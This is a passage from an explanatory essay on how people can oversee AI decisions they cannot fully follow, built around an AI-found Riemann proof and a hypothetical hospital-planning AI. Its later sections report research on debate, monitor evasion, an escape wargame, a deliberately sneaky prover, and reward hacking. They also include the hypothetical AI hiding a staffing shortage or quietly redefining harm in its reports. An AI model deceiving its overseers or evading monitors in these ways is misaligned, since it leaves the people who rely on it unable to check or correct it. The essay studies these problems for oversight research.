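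This gap is not always due to length, as another AI discovery from 2026 shows. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the original. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

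By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. People can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

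A mathematician can follow every step of this check without having to trust a computer, which nobody can do with the Riemann proof in Lean. Tao still thought the counterexample needed digesting. The calculation shows that the map works, but not how anyone could have thought of it or whether similar maps exist.

### What is a proof for?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. The people involved disagree about what a proof should provide, though hardly any of them doubt that Anthropic's is correct.

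Mathematicians had the same disagreement long before AI could prove anything difficult. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston wrote that he thought the resulting controversy arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He measured progress in mathematics by how much human understanding improved.

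In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply a similar standard to the AI proofs of 2026. They accept that formal proofs guarantee correctness better than ordinary ones. Ordinary proofs have gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, and the usual reason for trusting them is that someone could in principle formalise them. But mathematicians can understand an ordinary proof, pass on its ideas and use them to develop the subject. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be shareable, intelligible and insightful, and that the AI proofs do not meet this standard.

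De Toffoli and Duede also value proof because it gives people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone. This argument is less persuasive against the Riemann proof, because Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it. Anyone with a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. Whoever runs it would have to trust software and hardware, but De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust each other about results outside their own fields.

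Their point about insight is much stronger. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Not knowing why is a real loss for people who hoped the solution would teach them something about primes, but it matters much less to someone who only needs Miller's test to work. Whether the triumph is "empty" therefore depends on what someone wanted the proof for, and a mathematician may well want both the insight and a working test.

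Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, thinks some of the complaints come from people changing their standard for intelligence. Once a program reaches a milestone such as winning at chess, people tend to decide that the milestone never showed real intelligence. That may be true of some critics, but whether Claude is intelligent is a separate question from whether people understand its proof. Thurston complained about a computation that nobody thought was intelligent.

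### Will people get a readable version?

Letovsky also suggests that the AI may have found a version of the proof that is hard to follow. In the 1980s he studied how programmers understand software, and built a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a reference to a shared library. He hoped the shorter program would be easier to understand. He argues that a proof might likewise have many equivalent forms, some much more comprehensible than others, and that one obvious measure is how long each form is when written using a shared library of known concepts. An AI can make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument instead of defining an idea once and reusing it.

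There is already evidence that the first version was much longer than it had to be. Alpöge said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewrite he made with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The rewrite passed all of his team's checks.

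The rewriting also shows a weakness in using size as a measure. Sernau released two editions, and the one meant for reading is about 300,000 lines long, roughly four times as long as the compact one. Spelling things out helps readers, up to a point. Compression could also make a proof harder to understand if the shorter version relied on new definitions that meant nothing to people. A program that searched for the shortest possible library might fill it with concepts like Q, the quantity behind the invented hospital plan.

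Optimists expect people to do most of the remaining work. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a prediction that people will eventually read, understand and, if necessary, fix OpenAI's proofs, and will write enlightening accounts of them, though this "will take time". According to the same post, Claude produced a better-written version of one of the proofs on request. If an AI can do this routinely, the first versions may be unreadable mostly because they were written in haste.

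People can sometimes come to understand a difficult AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked an AI proof from October. It established a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. So even when an AI's proof is difficult, people may eventually understand it.

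With the Riemann proof itself, people have made progress on the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three parts:

1. A long chain of number theory produces an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit grows only slightly faster than √x, and it holds at every point of ranges that run from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
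2. If zeta had a zero with a real part greater than ½, its effect on these sums would eventually show up in those ranges and break the limit. So there is no such zero.
3. Away from the negative even numbers, the zeros come in mirror images on either side of the line with real part ½. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right, which the second step rules out. Every remaining zero must be on the line.

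The second and third steps use methods that mathematicians know well. An educated reader can learn from this outline why a zero in the wrong place would cause trouble, which is part of what understanding requires. The hard part is understanding why the limit in the first step holds.

Rubinstein is writing his own guide to the proof with help from Claude and other AI models. The first draft had 164 pages and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, together with two estimates that it proves from published results. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, so here too a reader has to rely on the Lean code for them.

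People may also find a shorter proof. Landymore mentions another mathematician who, after more than a decade of work, has released a human-written solution of fewer than 1,000 pages. If it is correct, people could understand why the hypothesis is true without following Claude's argument.

It is too early to say how long mathematicians will take to digest the proof, since the guides appeared within days of it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk about the proof that nearly overfilled a Cambridge lecture theatre, but few of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release will attract that much interest. If each took two specialists three months to digest, the whole release would need about 360 years of specialist work. Tao, quoted by McBurnett, proposes that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it, until a result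 has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

That would change what mathematicians reward, but it wouldn't make the work any faster, so the worry about speed from the previous section applies here too. Mathematicians have more time, though. People can spend thirty years on the Riemann proof and the hypothesis will still be true, whereas the health authority may have only two years before its AI replaces Q.

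### What carries over to decisions

The Riemann case weakens the claim that people must interpret an AI's reasoning to control what they accept from it. Nobody had to follow the 17 million lines, however alien the reasoning, because mathematicians had already agreed on a short statement of what they wanted and knew what it meant. People can also check some practical decisions without following the reasoning. For example, the health authority's staff can use a map and a list of addresses to check that everyone lives within 45 minutes of an emergency department.

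They could also borrow the method of testing a specification one clause at a time. Suppose the only requirements are that a plan meets the 45-minute rule, stays within budget and could have coped with the past five years' admissions. The staff could look for a terrible plan that passes all three, such as one that puts an emergency department in every town but staffs some of them with a single nurse on quiet nights. They would then add a clause about staffing and look for the next terrible plan. This is slow, but the staff can do it using what they know about hospitals, without having to understand Q.

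Arbitrary values like Lean's 1/0 = 0 also have practical counterparts. If the authority's database records an unknown travel time as 0 minutes, everyone on an island with no bridge will appear to be 0 minutes from a hospital. The computer will correctly report that the plan meets the requirement. Only someone who knows about the island and thinks to ask how the database treats it would notice the problem.

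A hospital plan is harder to check than a theorem, even when the requirement is exact. The zeta function is defined exactly in Lean, but travel times have to be measured and can change when a road floods. A proof about the function's zeros also covers all of them, whereas a plan can pass a simulation of the past five years and still fail in an epidemic unlike any in the records.

Many things people want from a plan, such as fairness to the elderly residents of one valley, can't be stated exactly, and judging those is a separate problem. But even an exact requirement isn't enough if people don't understand what it means. The authority could require the AI to keep Q below 40 at every hospital, and the staff could check this every week. But since they don't know what Q measures, they couldn't tell from the result whether patients were getting good care.

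## Can people judge decisions that cannot be formally checked?

The health authority can give its AI an exact limit on travel times, but not an exact definition of a fair plan. If the board ruled that no age group's average journey may grow by more than ten minutes, a plan could follow that rule and still seem unfair because the few people whose journeys grow most are dialysis patients who travel three times a week. Other decisions lack a specification because nobody has agreed how to weigh competing goals, such as shorter waits and shorter journeys, or because it will take years to find out whether the decision was right.

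Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable AI. Without a specification, a judge has to rely on other evidence, such as the AI's explanation, objections from another AI, the AI's written reasoning, or its record on earlier decisions. The hardest decisions to judge from any of this evidence are those that depend on a concept the judge lacks, as the hospital plan depends on Q.

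### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

A planner who receives a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons will be a better judge of it only if the reasons help her tell good advice from bad. A simple measure of this is

(share of right advice accepted) − (share of wrong advice accepted).

An explanation informs people if it increases the difference between how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. If it makes them accept more of both by about the same amount, it merely persuades them.

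In recent experiments, explanations have mostly persuaded people or made no measurable difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People accepted wrong advice 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% with them. The gap between accepting right and wrong advice grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

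In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict facts such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made people's predictions more accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but much of the increase seemed to come from wrong AI predictions.

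Other results are slightly more encouraging. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations neither increased nor reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although people rated some of the explanations as helpful.

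An experiment on nurse scheduling suggests one reason explanations help so little. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people who received an explanation spent more time looking at it and less at the shift plan. They accepted the AI's advice about as often as before. The explanation seems to have reassured them and replaced their own checking.

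A merely persuasive explanation can still improve decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose a planner makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and explanations make her 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice. She gains 4 points of accuracy from the good advice and loses 1 from the bad, so she is right 3 points more often. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, the same explanations would make her right 3 points less often. Their effect depends entirely on how reliable the AI is, so they have not made her any better at checking its advice.

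AI can also persuade people by making many claims quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders discuss UK policy with members of the public. The AI shifted people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

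Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The conversations were about political questions without a right answer, so the study measures persuasion rather than mistakes. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A board that votes on the day of the presentation would vote before the effect had faded.

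If the decisive step depends on Q, an explanation has to describe that step in familiar terms, such as bed numbers and staff rotas. The staff could check every claim in the explanation, find them all true, and still not know whether they were the real grounds for the decision.

### Setting one AI against another

A second AI might point out what an AI's explanation leaves out. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a safety method in which two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that false claims would be easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge could recognise the right answer without being able to find it alone. This works only if one of the debaters notices the decisive flaw and the judge recognises it as a flaw.

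Debate can be combined with recursive decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones and then splits those again. Suppose the board asks whether closing a maternity unit will make births less safe. The AI might divide this into how many women would have a longer drive, how much a longer drive adds to the risk, and how much safer the larger unit inland is. If every question splits into five, four rounds produce 5⁴ = 625 small questions. With decomposition alone, somebody has to answer all of them. In a debate, the opponent picks the answer it disputes at each level, so the judge follows one path of four steps and settles a single small question. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes a similar comparison: decomposition searches the whole width of the tree of questions, while methods in which AIs criticise each other's criticisms follow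 one branch down.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out, however, that some of the small questions will still call for judgement, and that experts may disagree about them. For example, two obstetricians might disagree about how much weight to give a study of rural births in another country. Mistakes also accumulate if the conclusion depends on many answers. If mistakes are independent, a judge who is right about 95% of small questions has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right when the conclusion depends on 20 of them (0.95²⁰).

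Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, which suggests that much of the benefit came from quoting evidence. In more recent studies, judges have the same information as the debaters but less ability or expertise.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Among judges who read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

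The percentages for debate are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and a group that size could quite easily score 57.6% by guessing, which would average 50%. The better evidence is that more judges changed their minds in the right direction than in the wrong one. When the researchers combined the judges' answers into group votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) earlier reported a smaller benefit for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

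Rhetoric can cancel out gains of this size. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression, without changing the evidence in the story. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. But an AI trained to win debates would also tend to keep whatever sways the judge.

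### How large a gap in ability can debate bridge?

Studies with AI judges can measure the gap between judge and debater more exactly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose and defend an answer to a programming or logic problem. In the debates, an equally strong critic then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Its score was the average of two marks out of 100, one for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong ones.

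| Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score when a critic takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

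The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, because it was about 9 points both for the two gpt-oss models and for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge, but debate helped only Qwen's judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the judges treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it without checking it. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single independent critique may be nearly as useful as a full debate.

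Debate can also make a weak judge more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Without a critic, the model reached 72.6% and then got worse, because it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training it on the true answers instead brought it to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best score without a critic and the score with true answers.

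The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit made the contest fairer, as it did with the AI that debated UK policy, but it left less room for nuance, which could be a problem for critiques of a ten-year hospital plan.

These experiments involve fairly small gaps compared with the one between a person and a superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They measured it with Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in strength into expected results. If an overseer is weaker by d points, its chance of winning is

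1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. General ability may matter more in some kinds of oversight than in others, so the researchers had language models play four oversight games and measured how skill at each game varied with a model's general rating.

| Task for the overseer | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 points |
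|---|---|
| Judge a debate | 51.7% |
| Identify a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Find sabotage in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated wargame | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for several stages of oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More stages make each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Success rates fall further when the AI at the end of the chain is stronger. The result for debate also looks better than it is, because a judge who picked a side at random would win half of all single debates. But Engels and colleagues found that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were not much harder to judge, so improving the judge may help. The study used early-2025 models and simple games, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a superintelligence.

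A debate that depends on a concept the judge lacks can reach a point she can't settle. One AI says that Q is a good guide to patient safety in an epidemic, and the other says it isn't. The planner can't check either claim, so she has to treat both as testimony, which is how judges behaved in the debates that failed to help. The opponent might get around this by deriving a prediction from the claim about Q. For example, if Q matters more than waiting times, the hospital with the higher Q of two with equal waiting times should have more emergency readmissions next month. The planner could check that prediction without understanding Q, but only after a month.

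### Training an AI to write answers that people can check

Developers can also train an AI to make its answers easier to judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this with school mathematics problems. The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

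The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimated whether they were correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover had to be either helpful, in which case it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or sneaky, in which case it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest tricks. The ideal result has two properties:

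- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to deceive it.

Real models can only approximate this. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct considerably more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

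The training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for people to find, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human test had design flaws. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. The researchers suspect that a verifier that is too weak may be fundamentally unable to check the work.

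Developers may be able to avoid most of the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions legible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solution in a form that is easier to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but nobody has yet measured the improvement with human judges.

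School mathematics is an easy test because everyone involved already knows the concepts. The researchers also used known answers to decide which solutions to reward, and nobody has such answers for fair hospital plans. A neater argument from Q doesn't help a planner who can't tell whether Q is the right quantity to use. A translator model might rewrite the argument without Q, if a version in familiar terms exists and is short enough to read.

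### How much does a model's written reasoning reveal?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text is part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike an explanation, which is written for an audience after the decision. A person or another AI can read the chain of thought for signs of mistakes or deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and other researchers from several rival companies, called this a "new and fragile opportunity".

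*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model has to need written reasoning for complex tasks. People have to be able to read the text, and it has to be faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text has to reveal more than watching the model's actions would.

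The faithfulness of written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. Someone can multiply 7 by 8 in their head and then write any justification they like, but most people need paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers, so their written work shows what they actually did. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, similarly argues that an AI's written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks but should be informative on tasks that the model can't complete without it.

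By that standard, the evidence got worse in 2026, because some models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and said the model can complete many more tasks without writing any out. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. However, OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

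Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Suppose a hospital AI writes that it will hide a staffing shortage from the board, and its developers penalise every sentence of that kind. The AI can avoid the penalty by reporting the shortage, or by hiding it and leaving out the sentence. The developers see the same improvement in the text either way, so the penalty may teach the AI to conceal its intentions. Developers can avoid penalising the written reasoning, but Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that other changes in training, or making models larger, could also make it less useful.

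Even a faithful chain of thought might not help the health authority evaluate its plan. The staff could read "Q on the coast will pass 60 in March, so move the beds inland" and still not know whether it was a good reason. They would more easily notice a sentence about misleading the board, because they already understand deception. Readable reasoning may therefore be more useful for catching bad intentions than for judging good-faith decisions based on unfamiliar concepts.

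### Judging an AI by its record

Of these kinds of evidence, only a track record requires no understanding of the AI's reasons. The authority could trust Q because decisions based on it have turned out well, much as a patient might trust a surgeon whose patients have a good survival rate. This works only if people find out how the decisions turned out and future cases resemble past ones.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the first condition matters. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of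 the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that may be due to chance. People generally trusted the AI from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw that it was wrong.

People have less reason to check an AI that is nearly always right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds that it is difficult to give people useful help in judging such an AI. A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If an AI has made 600 decisions without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 0.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions). At 200 decisions a day, that would be one serious mistake a day on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. It adds that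 readers should consider signs that the model can tell when someone is testing it, since it might behave differently at other times.

The authority could get feedback sooner by asking the AI to forecast next month's readmissions or waiting times and comparing the forecasts with what happened. After a year, the staff would know a good deal about how well Q predicts ordinary months, but much less about how well it predicts an epidemic or whether the whole plan was better than the alternatives. If the AI replaced Q after two years, they would have to start a new record for the replacement.

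## What must keep its meaning for human instructions to keep working?

The health authority can judge its AI by its record only if the board and the AI mean the same thing by a good record. Suppose the board told the AI to put patient safety first, and reports of serious harm have since fallen by a third. That is good news if "serious harm" still covers what it did when the board gave the instruction. But the AI may have changed its categories and now file some falls by elderly patients under "expected decline". The figure would then have improved without any patient being safer, even if the AI had never lied or disobeyed.

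The instruction therefore works only if its words and those in the reports keep referring to the same things as the AI's framework changes. This condition is called semantic stability.

### What would count as stable?

Researchers have no agreed definition of semantic stability. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, uses the term to mean that an AI keeps consistent positions on facts and values and openly explains any change. His example of a failure is a chatbot that says vaccines do not cause autism, then tells a user who disagrees that "there are debates". Kaluzhsky and Efirov (2026), in *Semantic Drift and the Stability of Operator Control*, study how the context drifted over the two months people spent writing a book-length text with an AI. They propose a coefficient for how well the operator stays in control.

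The board's problem is slightly different from both of these. The hospital AI could pass Natangelo's test by stating for ten years that patient safety comes first, while the phrase "patient safety" came to cover fewer and fewer patients.

A word can also keep its meaning while the list of examples it covers changes. When researchers found that other people's tobacco smoke causes lung cancer, a rule against harming colleagues began to cover smoking in the office. People had learned a fact about smoke, and "harm" meant what it had meant before. A useful definition of "same meaning" has to allow this kind of correction but exclude unannounced changes in what counts as harm.

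The four conditions below are a synthesis of the work in this section. None of the researchers has proposed them as a definition.

1. People and the AI agree on clear cases.
2. They can settle new cases in a way that people accept.
3. Changing an instruction changes the AI's conduct as people intended, and merely rewording it does not.
4. A report keeps its content when someone translates it from the AI's terms into human terms and back.

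The first condition is easy to test but weak. Suppose a panel of nurses and the AI each sort 200 past incidents into harm and no harm, and agree on 194. If the other six are the only incidents in which an elderly patient lost the ability to walk, the AI has a different concept of harm despite this agreement. The difference will matter most to the people in one valley, whom the plan already treats badly.

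*MetaAct* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in simulated environments, includes a small test of the third condition. Its "guards" are programs that block some of an agent's actions, and some of them take the agent's goal into account. The researchers replayed 715 actions after rewording the goals in four ways that kept their meaning, such as substituting synonyms, and the guards made the same decisions every time. When the researchers changed the goals' meaning, the guards blocked 22 more actions. This second test was needed because guards that ignored goals would also be unaffected by rewording.

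Language models do less well with the general instructions that developers give them. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on such instructions, finds that layered and explicitly ranked instructions can keep a model's behaviour consistent. But it cites studies in which models resolved conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and sometimes followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably. Changing the order of the instructions could also make outputs less stable. A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it, so these failures don't show that the models gave words unusual meanings. If the third condition fails, the board knows that something is wrong but needs other evidence to find out what.

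### What happens to a goal when the AI replaces its model of the world?

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the categories in which people state their aims and those in which an AI models the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) examined how one could arise inside a single machine. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain.

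De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One way to avoid it is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the room, not the agent's readings, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old model and O₁ the set of states in the new one. The goal is a utility function U, which gives every state in O₀ a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state x to a probability for each old state y. The new utility of x is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

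U′(x) = Σ φ(y | x) × U(y), summing over all y in O₀.

To choose φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction, so that the agent can use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what an action will do and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict similar sensory inputs. De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

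De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four places. The agent can step left or right, and it detects only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map that de Blanc's program found in ten attempts was as follows.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | New utility |
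|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore walk to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds at the ends of the corridor but much less in the middle. By his figures, someone who starts at the third of the five places and translates there and back returns to it only 28% of the time, and lands on each of its two neighbours about 36% of the time. If the goal had been to stand at the second place from the left, the agent would have given the new middle place a utility of about 0.5, although nobody had said it was half as good.

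The example works well because the agent can detect the wall at the right end of the corridor in both models. "Fair to the elderly" doesn't correspond to any comparable feature that the agent could detect in both.

The method also uses only the structure of the two models. Suppose the hospital AI's old model had a single category for emergency departments, and its new one separates those with a surgeon on site overnight from those with a surgeon on call. If the map sends both kinds to the old category, the translated goal gives them equal value. The board might care a great deal about the difference, but it never had a reason to say so, and nothing in the method would prompt the AI to ask.

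De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He aimed to get others to work on the problem. He also points out that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values when they do.

### When can two minds be sure of translating a concept?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives an exact answer for one kind of case. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these parts with a hidden variable, and their variables may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out hers, whichever variable he uses.

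They prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable, Λ, meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows Λ, learning about X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone can measure it from either side of the box, and once it is known, the molecules on one side provide almost no further information about those on the other. Redundancy is necessary because Bob is free to use the complete state of X₁, or that of X₂, as his variable, and Alice's concept has to be recoverable from whichever he chooses. The results also hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

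Patient safety is probably not a concept like temperature, which the board could expect to survive almost any change in the AI's framework. An inspector who saw only half of a hospital's wards could infer a problem that affected the whole building, such as a contaminated water supply, but would miss one careless surgeon in the other half. Wentworth and Lorell say that concepts of the required kind do not always exist. Their theorem also applies only where both sides make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would often predict better than people do. The AI might still be able to express "patient safety" in its own terms, but the board would have no mathematical guarantee that it could.

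### Getting an AI to report what it knows in human terms

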